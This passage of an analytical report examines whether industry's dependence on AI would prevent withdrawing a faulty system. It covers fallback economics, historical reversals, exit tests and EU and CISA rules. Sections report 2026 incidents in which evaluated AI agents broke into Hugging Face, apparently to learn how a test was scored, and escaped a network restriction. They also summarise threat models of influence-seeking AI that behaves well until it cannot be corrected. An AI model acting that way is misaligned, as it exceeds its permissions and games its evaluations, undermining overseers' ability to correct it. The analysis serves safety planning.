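Collingridge recommended decisions that are easy to correct, since he didn't think better forecasts would solve the problem. With such decisions, people can discover a mistake quickly, and finding and fixing it costs little. Genus and Stirling's *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* lists long lead times, large units, high capital costs and a need for specialised infrastructure as his warning signs of an inflexible technology. An AI optimiser added to an existing plant may have none of these, but a new pit designed around cabless trucks could have all four.

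Croy raises the serious objection that flexibility costs money, and nobody can say how much of it is worth buying without being able to predict a technology's effects. The mistakes that eventually appear might be trivial. He also thinks the dilemma is too stark, because people usually learn about a technology's effects gradually. He recommends developing some options that are easy to correct, without requiring that all of them be.

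A company deciding whether to keep its manual fallback knows roughly what the fallback costs and can estimate what a long stoppage would cost, but it is much less certain how likely it is to need the fallback.

### What a fallback is worth

Suppose a company can save 3 million a year by dismantling its fallback, which means dismissing the spare operators and selling the simulator. If it ever has to withdraw the AI, it will lose 10 million with the fallback and 100 million without it. If p is the chance of a withdrawal in any year, dismantling pays when

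p × (100 − 10) < 3, so p < 3.3%.

The company should therefore dismantle the fallback if it expects to withdraw the AI less than once in 30 years.

A long stoppage would also hurt the company's customers, workers and neighbours. Suppose the added loss to everyone, including the company, is 900 million instead of 90 million. Dismantling then makes sense for society only if p is below 3/900, or 0.33%, which is once in 300 years.

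If the true chance is 1% a year, the company saves 3 million and adds only 0.9 million to its own expected annual loss, while society's expected annual loss rises by 9 million. A careful company that judges the risk correctly can therefore still dismantle a fallback that society would want to keep. If the law or its contracts made it pay for 300 million of the added loss, its threshold would fall to 1%.

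These calculations treat the chance of withdrawal as known. Two 1974 papers, one by Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher and the other by Claude Henry, examined irreversible decisions that people have to make before they know enough. Arrow and Fisher considered whether to develop a wilderness. People can preserve it now and still build later if that proves better, but they can't restore it after building.

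Waiting therefore has an extra value, called quasi-option value, which the OECD defines as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. This value exists even for people who don't dislike risk. *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher, 1997) discusses how it relates to the option value that other economists find in delaying business investments.

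If the company thinks there is an 80% chance that p is 1% and a 20% chance that it is 10%, its average estimate of p is 2.8%. This is just under the threshold of 3.3%, so dismantling looks worthwhile. The company would gain an average of 3 − 0.028 × 90 = 0.48 million a year, or 9.6 million over 20 years.

Suppose the company will learn the true value of p after three years. If it waits and p turns out to be 1%, it can dismantle the fallback and gain 2.1 million a year for the remaining 17 years. If p is 10%, it keeps the fallback and avoids losing 6 million a year. On average, waiting is worth 0.8 × 17 × 2.1 = 28.6 million.

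| Decision | Expected gain over 20 years, compared with always keeping the fallback |
|---|---|
| Dismantle now | 9.6 million |
| Wait three years and learn the true risk | 28.6 million |
| Wait three years and learn only whether the plant had to withdraw its AI | 12.8 million |
| Dismantle now, learn the true risk after three years and rebuild for 5 million if necessary | 29.0 million |

The third row is more realistic for a company that learns only from its own plant. Three years without a withdrawal are quite likely even if p is 10%, so they are weak evidence about p. Records from many similar plants would make waiting much more valuable.

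The last row shows that the better choice depends on how much it costs to reverse the decision. If the company can rebuild the fallback for 5 million, it does slightly better by dismantling it now. In this example, waiting is better only if rebuilding costs more than about 7 million. A company that can quickly hire experienced operators from a neighbouring plant may have little reason to keep its own, unless the neighbour has stopped keeping them for the same reason.

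Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, points out that Arrow and Fisher assumed the information would arrive whether or not anyone developed the land. That assumption would fail for a decision to install an AI, since a company learns a lot about an AI by using it. It fits the decision to dismantle a fallback much better, because the company can keep the operators while it runs the AI and learns about its faults.

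### Reversals that succeeded

Companies have sometimes gone back to manual work. Whitehaven Coal began by running six driverless Hitachi trucks at its Maules Creek mine in Australia, according to Mining Magazine's *Whitehaven starts autonomous hauling at Maules Creek*. The mine had 45 trucks of that class, as the engine supplier Cummins (2023) reported, so most of them still had drivers.

After about three and a half years, Whitehaven had to decide whether to adopt or abandon the system. The mine's output was 15% lower in the 2023 financial year than the year before. International Mining mentions the need to keep driverless and ordinary trucks apart, but also bad weather and water in the pit.

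Whitehaven ended the trial and planned to return to fully manned operation in the first quarter of 2024. Its managing director said the better availability of workers influenced the decision, according to AMSJ's *Employer cancels driverless truck plan at coal mine*. The company also hoped to "release productivity constraints", as Mining Monthly's *Whitehaven ending Maules Creek AHS trial* reports.

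Whitehaven's Daunia mine had already become fully autonomous, according to Mining Monthly's *Whitehaven not ruling out further automation*. When its driverless trucks performed poorly, Whitehaven worked with Caterpillar to improve them, Mining Monthly reported. The company may simply have expected the system to improve, but bringing back drivers would also have been a much bigger change than at Maules Creek, where manned trucks had never stopped running.

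Tesla made a similar retreat in 2018, after it tried to automate much of the assembly of its Model 3 car and production fell far behind schedule. The company removed a complicated network of conveyors, set up another assembly line in a large tent with more manual work, and reached its target of 5,000 cars a week around the end of June. Elon Musk, its chief executive, called the excessive automation his mistake.

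Tesla and Whitehaven abandoned systems that had disappointed them, and did so before workers, customers and competitors had adjusted to those systems. Neither case shows that a company can easily give up automation that works well.

Toyota reintroduced manual work into successful factories. In 2014 Bloomberg reported that it had set up about 100 manual work areas in its Japanese plants, partly so that workers would understand the work well enough to improve the machines. At one plant, workers who forged crankshafts by hand helped reduce waste on the automated line. The programme's leader, Mitsuru Kawai, had joined Toyota in the 1960s and remembered how people did the work before robots. Because Toyota kept its robots, it recovered knowledge of the process without having to match their output by hand.

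The US Navy also restored a skill that a reliable technology had displaced. By 2006, its academy had stopped teaching officers to navigate by the stars because satellite navigation was easier and far more accurate. The academy resumed teaching it in 2015 because of concern that an enemy could jam or attack the satellites. Experienced navigators were still available after this short gap, and the US Merchant Marine Academy had never stopped teaching the subject. A sextant is also cheap and needs no change to the ship, although it typically fixes a position to within a mile or two, compared with a few metres for satellite navigation.

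Restoring physical controls took more work. In 2017 the destroyer USS John S. McCain collided with a tanker near Singapore, and ten sailors died. Investigators found that the ship's touch-screen steering and throttle controls had made mistakes more likely. In 2019 the Navy announced that it would fit physical throttles to destroyers with that system. Because it owned the ships, it could order the change, and it could convert them one at a time while the others stayed in service.

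Satellite timing has proved much harder to back up. Telephone networks, power grids and stock exchanges use the clocks on navigation satellites to synchronise their equipment. In January 2016, an error made while retiring an American satellite made some timing signals wrong by about 13 microseconds for several hours, which triggered alarms in telecommunications equipment.

In 2010 the US government shut down Loran-C, a land-based network of radio stations that could have been upgraded into a backup for GPS. In 2018 Congress called for a new land-based timing system to be ready within two years if it received funding, but no system was ready by the deadline. China kept its own stations and added more, so the obstacle was not a lack of technical knowledge. By the test for degrees of dependence, the US case is closer to lock-in than to irreversible dependence.

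A telephone company can buy an atomic clock that keeps time for days or weeks if the satellites fail, but it can't build a national timing network alone. The satellite signal is free, and most of the benefit of a national backup would go to other users. Tesla could remove its own conveyors and the Navy could refit its own ships, but someone would have to pay for a satellite timing backup on behalf of thousands of organisations that each find it cheaper to wait.

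## Whether dependence would prevent correction of a faulty AI

A company that can't give up an AI system may be content with it while it works. Dependence becomes a safety problem when the AI has a serious fault and nobody can repair, replace or withdraw it in time. Some writers on AI risk fear that whole economies could reach this position. Their argument has five steps.

1. Critical production comes to run on AI.
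2. Withdrawing the AI then costs more than companies or governments will accept.
3. Some serious faults appear only after that point, possibly including aims that differ from ours.
4. No substitute free of the same fault is ready.
5. Correction therefore fails or comes too late.

Most of the reasoning comes from three works, none of them mainly about industrial plants. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect companies that refuse to let AI guide their decisions to lose out to competitors that accept it. Once AI sets the pace of business, companies need more AI to keep up, and people lose the skills to take back control. The result is "irreversible entanglement", in which nobody can separate essential infrastructure and markets from AI "without risking collapse". Hendrycks and colleagues compare this with a power grid, which a country can't switch off without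 immense harm. People would give up control through many small decisions that each save time or money, without anyone having to seize it.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) explains why society might not resist. Economies and governments serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but also because they need people's work. A state funded by taxes on AI profits has less reason to listen to its citizens, and companies that profit from AI can use their wealth to influence the rules. The paper argues that people's loss of influence could be "effectively irreversible" even if no AI system tries to gain power. It also describes "anticipatory disinvestment", in which companies stop investing in human skills that they expect AI to replace. A plant could stop training operators years before an AI can do their job.

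In *What failure looks like*, Christiano (2019) describes how faults in AI systems might appear only after society depends on them. He suggests that training might produce systems that act to increase their own influence. They would behave well at first, because being useful is a good way to gain influence. Eventually society could no longer recover if many automated systems failed together, and the influence-seeking systems would then have less reason to cooperate. A war, natural disaster or cyber attack might set off the failure. Christiano finds it very plausible that training would produce such systems, but says he doesn't know how often.

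Evidence for one step towards a permanent loss of control does little to support the others. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) point out in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that delegating work to AI does not by itself establish such a loss, because people may keep the right to decide, other options, and institutions that can change the arrangement. In *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025) describe some experts who expect heavy automation without a loss of control, with people still taking part in the economy as owners and consumers.

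### How quickly industry is handing over control

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect critical work to come under AI control slowly. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they compare AI with electricity. Electricity's effect on productivity took nearly 40 years to appear after the first central power station opened, because factories had to change their layout and way of working.

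Safety concerns slow adoption further. Narayanan and Kapoor examined about 50 uses of software that makes predictions about individuals, such as whether they will commit a crime. Most relied on simple statistical methods that were decades old. A more complex hospital tool for predicting sepsis did well in its developer's tests but later missed two-thirds of cases.

They also expect people to stay in control, though seldom by approving each action. If a company insists on such approval, they argue, either people will approve actions without really checking them or the company will lose business to a less careful competitor. Hendrycks and colleagues say much the same about competition. The two sides disagree about whether audits, monitoring, restricted access and automatic shutdowns can replace approval. Judging from separate safety systems, these measures seem able to do so for accidents that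 engineers have foreseen, but not for slow damage or a bad decision repeated at many sites.

Industrial adoption up to 2026 mostly fits Narayanan and Kapoor's account. Yokogawa's learned controller will have taken eight years to go from invention to a standard part of the company's control system. Driverless haul trucks have been in commercial service since 2008, yet many mines still use drivers. At JSR and Fadhili, the existing safety functions stayed in place when the AI took over.

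A single company can adopt automation much faster than its industry. The Yimin mine put 100 trucks without cabs into service at once. Critical production as a whole doesn't run on AI, but some sites already depend on automation that they could not quickly remove. Little of that automation uses machine learning, so it is better evidence of how dependence forms than of how learned systems fail.

*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to the essay, accepts that adoption is slow where safety matters but objects that Narayanan and Kapoor use such points to play down AI's impact. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves make an exception for very rapid adoption, which might leave regulators unable to intervene in time. They also leave military AI out of their analysis, though Hendrycks and colleagues consider it among the uses of AI that governments would find hardest to give up.

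A rough calculation shows why the speed matters. Suppose a fault in an AI controller appears about once in 500 plant-years, and 10 plants use the controller at first. If the number of plants N grows continuously at a rate g, the plants have together run for (N − 10)/g years by the time there are N of them. The fault is therefore likely to appear at around

N = 10 + 500g.

If adoption grows 10% a year, about 60 plants use the controller by then. If it doubles every year, g is 0.69 and the number is about 357. With slower adoption, far fewer plants are exposed when people find the fault.

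However, reaching 60 plants takes about 18 years in this example, compared with about five years to reach 357. With the same staff turnover as in the earlier example, the first plants will have kept only 3 of every 20 experienced operators by then. Slow adoption therefore limits how many plants depend on a faulty AI, but it can leave the earliest users more dependent.

### The price of withdrawal

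Suppose a government learns that a widely used AI model may have a dangerous fault, and that the repair will take 18 days. Let q be the probability that the danger is real, H the harm the fault would then do before the repair, and W the cost of withdrawing the model in the meantime. Withdrawal is worthwhile if

q × H > W, so q > W/H.

In an invented example where an idle plant loses 1 million a day and H is 5 billion, the government needs much stronger evidence once plants depend on the model.

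| Who uses the model | Cost of 18 days without it | Withdraw if the danger is more likely than |
|---|---|---|
| Offices only | 0.1 billion | 2% |
| Offices and 200 plants that can run at 70% by hand | 1.2 billion | 24% |
| Offices and 200 plants that have to stop | 3.7 billion | 74% |

A government that saw a 20% chance that the model was faulty would withdraw it in the first case and leave it running in the other two. But a faulty model that controls 200 plants can probably do more harm than one that only serves offices. If H rises to 20 billion, the threshold in the last case falls from 74% to about 19%, and a 20% chance is enough to justify withdrawal. Dependence is most likely to prevent correction when the harm is hard to prove, builds up slowly or falls on people who would lose nothing from a shutdown.

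The threshold for shutting down a faulty AI can rise without any new AI. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes a gradual loss of control as a series of smaller disruptions that weaken society until one critical event causes a catastrophe. In industry, each cut in stocks, spare equipment or trained operators would make the next shutdown more expensive.

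Companies and governments do sometimes shut down systems they depend on, despite enormous costs. Jaguar Land Rover shut down its computer systems after the 2025 cyber attack, and Norsk Hydro disconnected its plants. Nuclear power supplied about a quarter of Japan's electricity before the Fukushima accident of March 2011, but in May 2012 none of the country's reactors were running. Japan managed by saving electricity and burning more imported fuel in existing power stations.

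So people do sometimes withdraw something essential. But all three acted after the danger had become obvious, and Japan had other power stations to fall back on. A government that only suspects a fault, in an industry with no fallback, would find the decision much harder.

### Faults that appear late

Ordinary faults can stay hidden for months, as the one in CrowdStrike's software did. An AI controller can have such a fault without having any aims. The learned controller at JSR moves two valves and has no information about the world beyond its column, so there is little reason to worry that it is behaving well to gain influence. Christiano's concern applies to systems that understand their surroundings well enough to plan, which could include future versions of the LLM agents that companies are testing in control rooms.

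Narayanan and Kapoor reply that companies give AI important work only after it has done well on less important work. They argue that a company would soon stop using a robot that ignored traffic laws because someone told it to fetch paperclips quickly. They call catastrophic misalignment (an AI acting against its developer's or user's intentions, with disastrous results) a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that further research might settle whether it is.

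Gradual promotion is good at catching faults that appear in routine use, but less so if the AI can tell a test from real work, or if the fault depends on conditions that only arise once the AI controls many plants. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that leading models have already shown some deception. They consider this an engineering problem, and point out that developers can detect deception by examining a model's internal workings and using other AI systems. Christiano is less confident in automated checks. He argues that if people need AI to supervise AI, the supervising systems may develop the same tendency to seek influence.

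The two views also differ on whether small failures will give enough warning. On the normal-technology view, small failures should lead to redesign and better rules long before a catastrophe. Christiano fears that people will fix small failures so well that they never see a medium-sized one alarming enough to justify expensive precautions. A plant manager, for example, may find it hard to defend the cost of spare operators after ten years in which the AI caused only brief stoppages.

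### When another model can take over

How easily a plant can escape a fault in its AI depends on whether it needs that particular model or just needs some AI model. If an LLM that advises operators turns out to be faulty, for example, a company may be able to switch to another one the same day.

| What the plant can't do without | Possible replacement | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| One version of a model | The previous version | The fault is older than both, or the provider no longer offers the old version |
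| One supplier | Another supplier's model | It has the same fault, or nobody has tested it at this plant |
| AI of any kind | Conventional controllers and operators | The controllers are gone, or the operators lack practice |
| Other companies that use AI | Stocks and imports | The same fault has stopped those companies too |

LLMs from different companies often make the same mistakes, and they may also share deeper problems. Dung and Mai (2025) study alignment techniques, the methods developers use to stop AI from causing harm. Every technique sometimes fails, so developers combine several, but this gives much less protection if the techniques tend to fail in the same circumstances. Likewise, if suppliers all use similar techniques, a plant that changes supplier may get a different model with the same weakness.

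Even if a replacement AI is sound, a company needs evidence that it works at its own plant, which can take months to collect. The company can switch quickly only if it has already tested the replacement and kept it up to date.

The replacement may also lack capacity. Suppose one provider serves 50% of the plants that use AI, and two others serve 30% and 20%. If each of the two could take on 10% more plants, together they would have room for only one in ten of the first provider's plants. A company that planned to switch to a competitor in an emergency might be unable to, because hundreds of others could be trying to switch at the same time.

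Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, offer another way to avoid depending on a provider. In a later essay, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, Kapoor and Narayanan put them only months behind the most capable closed models. A plant that runs a copy on its own computers can keep working when a provider suspends its service. But separate copies make a faulty model harder to correct, because nobody can repair or withdraw them all at once and each owner has to act.

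### What happened in 2026

Several events in 2026 tested whether AI companies can correct their own systems. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. METR, which evaluates AI systems, reported that about 700 of some 1,200 agents joined the attack and seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test was scored. Anthropic also disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests.

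Leo Simonovich of Siemens Energy argues in the trade magazine POWER that operators of critical infrastructure should treat these incidents as near-misses. He heads the company's industrial security business, so he has a commercial interest in the subject. His main concern is that AI can find and exploit a weakness within 15 minutes, whereas infrastructure companies take months to discover and recover from an attack. He expects suppliers to issue many more software updates and stop supporting many older products. That would close weaknesses sooner but also force plants to replace or retest equipment more often.

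The incidents support part of the entanglement argument. The agents took unauthorised actions as side effects of pursuing another goal. The problem occurred at two competing companies, so a plant that switched from OpenAI to Anthropic in July would not have escaped it. But the incidents were discovered during testing, before many plants depended on such agents, and they are the kind of warning that Christiano fears might never come. They also don't show that the agents had lasting aims of their own.

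Correction was possible, but it was not immediate or complete. The attack on Hugging Face took place between 11 and 13 July. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company realised on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out. In August, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in part of its training. On 20 September, another agent got past a network restriction during training and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that training run and said it would "pause all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models. A suspension of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 lasted about 18 days.

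*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of two well-known accounts of gradual disempowerment, points out that such accounts assume uninterrupted progress in AI. The pauses show that a company can interrupt its progress, at least for some weeks. But competitors did not all have to stop at the same time, so the pauses are weak evidence about whether an entire industry would stop.

The pauses are also weak evidence about plants, because the companies that paused were mostly interrupting their own work. "Inference with tool-use" means running a model that can operate other software, which is how an LLM agent changes a plant's targets. A provider that stopped all such use for its customers during a repair would disconnect every plant agent that relied on its models, causing an outage at those plants.

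Suppose the chlorine factory from the earlier examples had been unable to run without a model that its provider suspended for 18 days. If the waterworks' other producer had relied on the same model, the waterworks would have used up their 5 days of stock and then gone 13 days without chlorine. But if operators could have run the factory by hand at 70% of normal output, the waterworks would have fallen short by less than half a day's supply. The plant's fallback matters more than the provider in determining whether a suspension like the one in 2026 is a nuisance or an emergency.

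A provider that knew suspending a model would cause such shortages might wait for stronger evidence before doing so, or leave the decision to a government. In 2026, OpenAI could pause its training without first considering whether waterworks could keep operating.

### An AI that maintains its own hardware

Plants may need AI, but so far AI also needs people to mine copper, make chips, repair power stations and replace broken computers. People could in principle stop a faulty AI by withholding any of this work, even if doing so was very expensive. They would lose this option if AI no longer needed them.

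In Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra uses "self-sufficient AI" to mean AI systems that are connected to factories, mines, chip plants and robots, and can maintain themselves and grow in number without human work. Such systems could keep their power stations running even if a plague killed everyone. They would be hard to switch off because people would no longer have anything the AI needed.

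In *The Industrial Explosion*, which they call a rough research note, Davidson and Hadshar (2025) describe how AI might expand industry in three stages. They expect advanced AI to begin by directing human workers. More productive workers would double physical output, better-run organisations would triple it and a larger manual workforce would double it again. Together, that is a 12-fold increase, which they round to about 10 because they are unsure of each factor. Robots would then replace the workers and build more robots. Finally, very small machines might assemble materials almost atom by atom, and Davidson and Hadshar think the capacity for physical work could eventually double in days or weeks.

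People would keep much of their power while AI only directed their work, since they could refuse to do it. They would have less power once robots could also do the repairs.

AI Frontiers' *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* estimates a slower rate, using official US figures on what each industry buys from the others to calculate how much equipment and material an automated economy would need to copy itself. If its mines, factories and power stations could produce their own equivalent in a year and put all of it to work, the economy would double every year. If half the output went to consumers or to replacing worn-out machines, the economy would grow by 50% a year and double in about 20 months. The essay concludes that physical output would double roughly once a year, growing about a thousandfold in a decade.

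All of this is argument about the future. What people have observed is much more modest.

| What self-sufficiency would require | What industry had by 2026 |
|---|---|
| Mines that AI can open, run and repair | Driverless trucks in some mines, with people maintaining them |
| Factories that build complete factories | Robots that build robots at FANUC, unattended for limited periods |
| Chip plants that make and repair their own equipment | Programs that adjust individual steps, such as polishing |

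The difficulty of making chips is a particularly strong objection to the idea that an AI could quickly become self-sufficient. The most advanced chips require machines from the Dutch company ASML that use light to print extremely fine patterns on silicon. According to the World Economic Forum's *The myth of AI sovereignty* (2026), even China, with its large market and centrally directed capital, will have no domestic alternative for years. A self-sufficient AI would have to reproduce these machines and their supply chain. A much more capable AI might do so faster than a country can, but that is the claim in dispute and can't be assumed.

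Raw materials also limit growth. A mine with enough ore for 100 years at its present rate would be empty in less than seven years if it doubled production every year. New mines often take more than a decade to open, partly because of permits and opposition from neighbours. Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, a conversation between Davidson and the philosopher Will MacAskill, discusses natural resource limits and their view that the case for self-reinforcing growth is stronger for physical industry than for software.

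There are also economic objections. Somebody has to pay for the first robot factories, and investors may prefer projects that serve existing customers. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect tasks to lose value once machines can do them cheaply, and people to move to work that machines can't yet do. Kulveit and colleagues think demand might not be much of a limit, because an AI-dominated economy could put most of its output into more computers and power stations. They assume much of the loss of human control that they are trying to explain, though ordinary competition between companies that build data centres could start the process.

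A smaller version of the problem can arise without any of these advances. Suppose an AI controls the power station that supplies its own computers. If the AI makes a mistake that shuts the station down, it also switches itself off, and the operators have to restart the station without it. Something similar happened to Facebook in October 2021. A faulty command disconnected its data centres from the internet for about six hours and disabled many of the tools its engineers would normally have used to fix the problem, so some had to go to the data centres in person.

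## Measures and rules that keep withdrawal possible

Withdrawing an AI is usually harder than switching it off, because something else then has to run the process. A company can prepare for that much more cheaply before it installs the AI than after relying on it for ten years.

### Seven measures

| Measure | Failure it protects against | Main cost | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Giving the AI authority in stages | A fault that appears only once the AI controls equipment | Delayed savings | Yokogawa introduced its controllers this way, but nobody has published a comparison with faster introductions |
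| Timed drills without the AI | Lost skills, missing procedures | Lost output and some added risk | Studies of pilots and doctors, very little from plants |
| A second supplier with a different model | A fault in one model, or its suspension | A second licence and more testing | Tests of LLMs, whose shared errors vary widely between pairs |
| Local operation without the cloud | A network or data-centre failure | Computers and staff on site | Strong for outages, none for faults in the model itself |
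| Manual controls | Loss of the AI and its substitutes | Cabs, panels and trained people | Norsk Hydro's manual work, the US Navy's return to physical throttles |
| Stocks and spare capacity | Any stoppage, whatever the cause | Money tied up, hazards of storage | Simple arithmetic |
| Contracts that secure data and exit | A supplier that closes, raises prices or drops the product | Legal work, perhaps a higher price | Little so far |

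With staged authority, an AI might advise for three months, then change a reactor's temperature target by up to 1 °C, then by up to 3 °C. The company decides in advance what the AI must achieve to gain authority and which mistakes would reduce that authority. If the AI would save 3 million a year with full authority, each three-month stage costs up to 750,000 in delayed savings. The stages help with withdrawal only if the company keeps the previous arrangement working. If a plant dismisses its operators a week after the AI takes over, it can't return control to them.

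A second model is most useful if it already runs in the background, receiving the same live data as the first and calculating commands that the equipment does not carry out. Engineers can then check how often both models fail on the same episodes. Suppose they replay 200 difficult episodes from the plant's records, and the first model mishandles 10 and the second 12. If their errors were independent, they would both fail on fewer than one episode on average. If they both fail on 6, the second model would have helped in only 4 of the first model's 10 failures.

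CISA suggests asking suppliers whether their product can work on site or without a continuous internet connection. A plant can also disconnect the AI from the internet during a maintenance stop and see how long it keeps working. Some programs stop because they can't confirm their licence online.

A site can keep manual controls for only part of its operations. A mine with 70 working trucks could keep cabs in enough of them to run 21 manually, or 30% of the fleet. With four crews, it would need 84 drivers, instead of 280 for the whole fleet, and they could do other jobs at the mine as long as they drove regularly.

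Stocks protect against every kind of failure, including unforeseen ones, but some products are dangerous to store. A large tank of chlorine, for example, endangers everyone living nearby. Waterworks can store a chlorine solution instead, though it slowly loses strength.

CISA recommends that buyers' contracts let them switch AI features off themselves and require suppliers to tell them about any signs they find that the AI can give bad advice. The EU's Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, gives users of connected machines a right to the data those machines produce. It also stops cloud providers from charging customers to switch from 12 January 2027. But a plant has no general right to its supplier's trained model, so it may leave the supplier with ten years of data and still have to train a new controller.

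### An exit test at one plant

An exit test measures what happens when a plant loses its AI. Suppose a plant makes a chemical that waterworks need, and its customers hold 8 days of stock. An AI has set the plant's operating targets for six years. The company wants to know how long operators need to take over, how much they can produce, and how long the plant would need to return to full output without this AI.

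Before the test, the company rehearses on a simulator and builds up a little extra stock. Managers then agree on the conditions for abandoning the test. The safety instrumented system stays on throughout. At 8 a.m. on a Monday, engineers disconnect the AI's commands, its network connection and the supplier's remote support. The test lasts 72 hours, so that each of the plant's five crews works at least one shift.

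The handover takes 8 hours, during which the plant produces nothing. Staff spend most of that time finding someone with the authority and the password to return the controllers to manual settings. The operators then discover that one of their concentration readings was an estimate by the AI. They now send samples to the laboratory and wait two hours for each result, so they run the plant cautiously at 60% of normal output.

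A three-day test can't show how long full recovery takes, so engineers estimate it from the work involved. Connecting another supplier's model would take 10 days and testing it would take 30, for a total of 40 days.

If h is the handover time in days, k the share of output kept and T the time to full recovery, the plant loses

L = h + (1 − k)(T − h)

days of output. With h = 1/3, k = 0.6 and T = 40, that is 16.2 days. After using their 8 days of stock, customers would be short of 8.2 days' supply. The company can use the formula to compare improvements.

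| Change | Output lost | Customers' shortage |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16.2 days | 8.2 days |
| Halve the handover to 4 hours | 16.1 days | 8.1 days |
| Buy an instrument that measures the concentration, and run at 80% | 8.3 days | 0.3 days |
| Connect and mostly test the second model in advance, and recover in 15 days | 6.2 days | None |
| Double customers' stocks to 16 days | 16.2 days | 0.2 days |

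A faster handover barely helps the customers, because this plant can safely stand idle for 8 hours. For the ventilation of an underground coal mine, the handover time would matter most. Running the plant at 60% would also make the customers' stock last about 19 days instead of 8, which might give them time to find another producer.

The test loses the plant 1.4 days of output, worth 280,000 if each day earns 200,000. The company can reduce this loss by testing just before a planned maintenance stop, when it would be slowing production anyway. It should repeat the test after major changes to the AI or the staff, with a different fault each time.

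### The advice from nine security agencies

CISA published guidance on AI in operational technology on 3 December 2025 with eight other agencies, from the United States, Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The guidance is voluntary and advises that every AI-run process be able to return to conventional automation or manual control. This advice is the closest thing to an international statement on withdrawing from AI in industry.

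The agencies advise companies to limit AI's active control of equipment "without a human in the loop". They also suggest using safety thresholds or separate sensors to decide when a person has to step in. A plant could let the AI move a valve freely within a narrow range and require approval for anything outside it. Requiring approval for every movement would be impractical, because a learned controller that moves a valve every 30 seconds makes 960 movements in an eight-hour shift, and nobody can think carefully about each of them.

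The agencies are firmer about LLMs, writing that they "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" because they can invent plausible but false information. This advice still allows LLMs to summarise alarms or suggest maintenance. It is less clear whether it would rule out the design by Vyas and colleagues, in which a separate program checks the LLM's plans. Models have improved greatly since December 2025, but a safety function needs evidence about rare failures, which better average answers don't provide.

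The guidance also warns that workers who rely heavily on AI may lose the manual skills they need when it fails. It recommends setting clear procedures and training people to check the AI against other evidence, such as vibration, voltage or what they can see and hear. But it doesn't specify how often operators should run the process themselves or how a company should test whether they can. It also claims that human oversight keeps people trained for emergencies, but Bainbridge's work gives reason to doubt this.

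Even if every company followed the guidance, an industry could come to depend on one model without anyone noticing. The agencies ask each company to list its AI components and whatever relies on them, but the lists stay with the companies. Suppose ten equal plants make all of a region's supply of a chemical, and six of them use the same model. If that model becomes unavailable and the six can keep only 30% of their output by hand, the region's supply falls to 58%. Each of the six may have a sensible plan to buy from the others. To see the problem, a regulator would need to know only which model and cloud service each plant uses and the three results of its exit test.

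### Which industrial AI the EU regulates

The EU's AI Act places its main duties on systems it classes as high-risk. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an EU regulation in force since 27 July 2026, postponed those duties and changed how they apply to machinery.

An industrial AI system can count as high-risk under the Act in two ways. First, its use may be listed in Annex III, which covers sensitive uses such as safety components in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. The 2026 amendments did not change that list, and mining, oil refining, chemicals and manufacturing are not on it. Second, the system may be a safety component of a product covered by certain EU safety laws, or be such a product itself, if the law requires an independent body to assess that product.

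The amended Act also narrows what counts as a safety component. An AI used solely to improve performance or automate a task doesn't qualify, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. An optimiser that saves steam normally wouldn't qualify. A learned controller that could overheat a reactor might qualify as a safety component, but it would still have to belong to a listed use or product. A controller that a chemical company adds to its own existing reactor may not meet that condition.

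| Industrial AI | Treatment in EU law | Main date |
|---|---|---|
| Safety component in water, gas, heating or electricity supply | High-risk under the AI Act | 2 December 2027 |
| Safety component in pressure equipment or equipment for explosive atmospheres, if the product needs independent assessment | High-risk under the AI Act | 2 August 2028 |
| Safety component in machinery, if the product needs independent assessment | High-risk, with the detailed requirements to come through the Machinery Regulation | 2 August 2028 |
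| Optimiser whose failure would endanger nobody | Not high-risk as a safety component | None |

Most AI in mines and factories will therefore not be subject to the high-risk duties. One exception is AI that monitors individual workers' performance, which can be high-risk under the Act's employment rules.

Even where the duties apply, they deal more with stopping the AI than with running without it. People must be able to override a high-risk system and bring it to a safe stop, and a company that has reason to think the system has become dangerous must suspend its use. A waterworks could meet both requirements and still have nobody who can supply water without the AI. All companies that use AI must also support their staff's "AI literacy", but the amended Act doesn't require any particular level of knowledge, and staff who understand an AI may still be unable to do its job.

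The high-risk duties apply to a system already in service before the relevant date only if its design later changes significantly. A private waterworks that installs an AI system in November 2027 could therefore run it for years without meeting those duties. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change.

### Machines that keep learning

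The EU's Machinery Regulation, which replaces a directive from 2006, applies from 20 January 2027. It requires an independent body to assess safety components that use machine learning and have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour", as well as learning systems built into a machine to perform a safety function. An AI that stops a press when someone's hand is too close could fall under this rule, but one that sets the press's working speed usually wouldn't.

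The regulation comes unusually close to requiring that people remain able to correct AI. If a machine has self-evolving behaviour and works with some autonomy, its control system must keep it within its defined task and space, and it must be possible to correct the machine at all times to keep it safe. The manufacturer must also make it possible to record data on safety decisions and keep it for a year.

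A controller that keeps learning in the factory clearly counts as self-evolving, but it is debatable whether the term covers the many industrial controllers that stop learning before they are installed. The pumps and compressors in a chemical plant count as machines, though the plant as a whole usually doesn't.

The European Union changed the AI Act so that its high-risk requirements will not apply directly to machinery. The European Commission must instead add equivalent requirements to the new Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. Manufacturers will therefore work under the regulation for about 18 months without the AI requirements.

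### Western Australia's code for driverless mines

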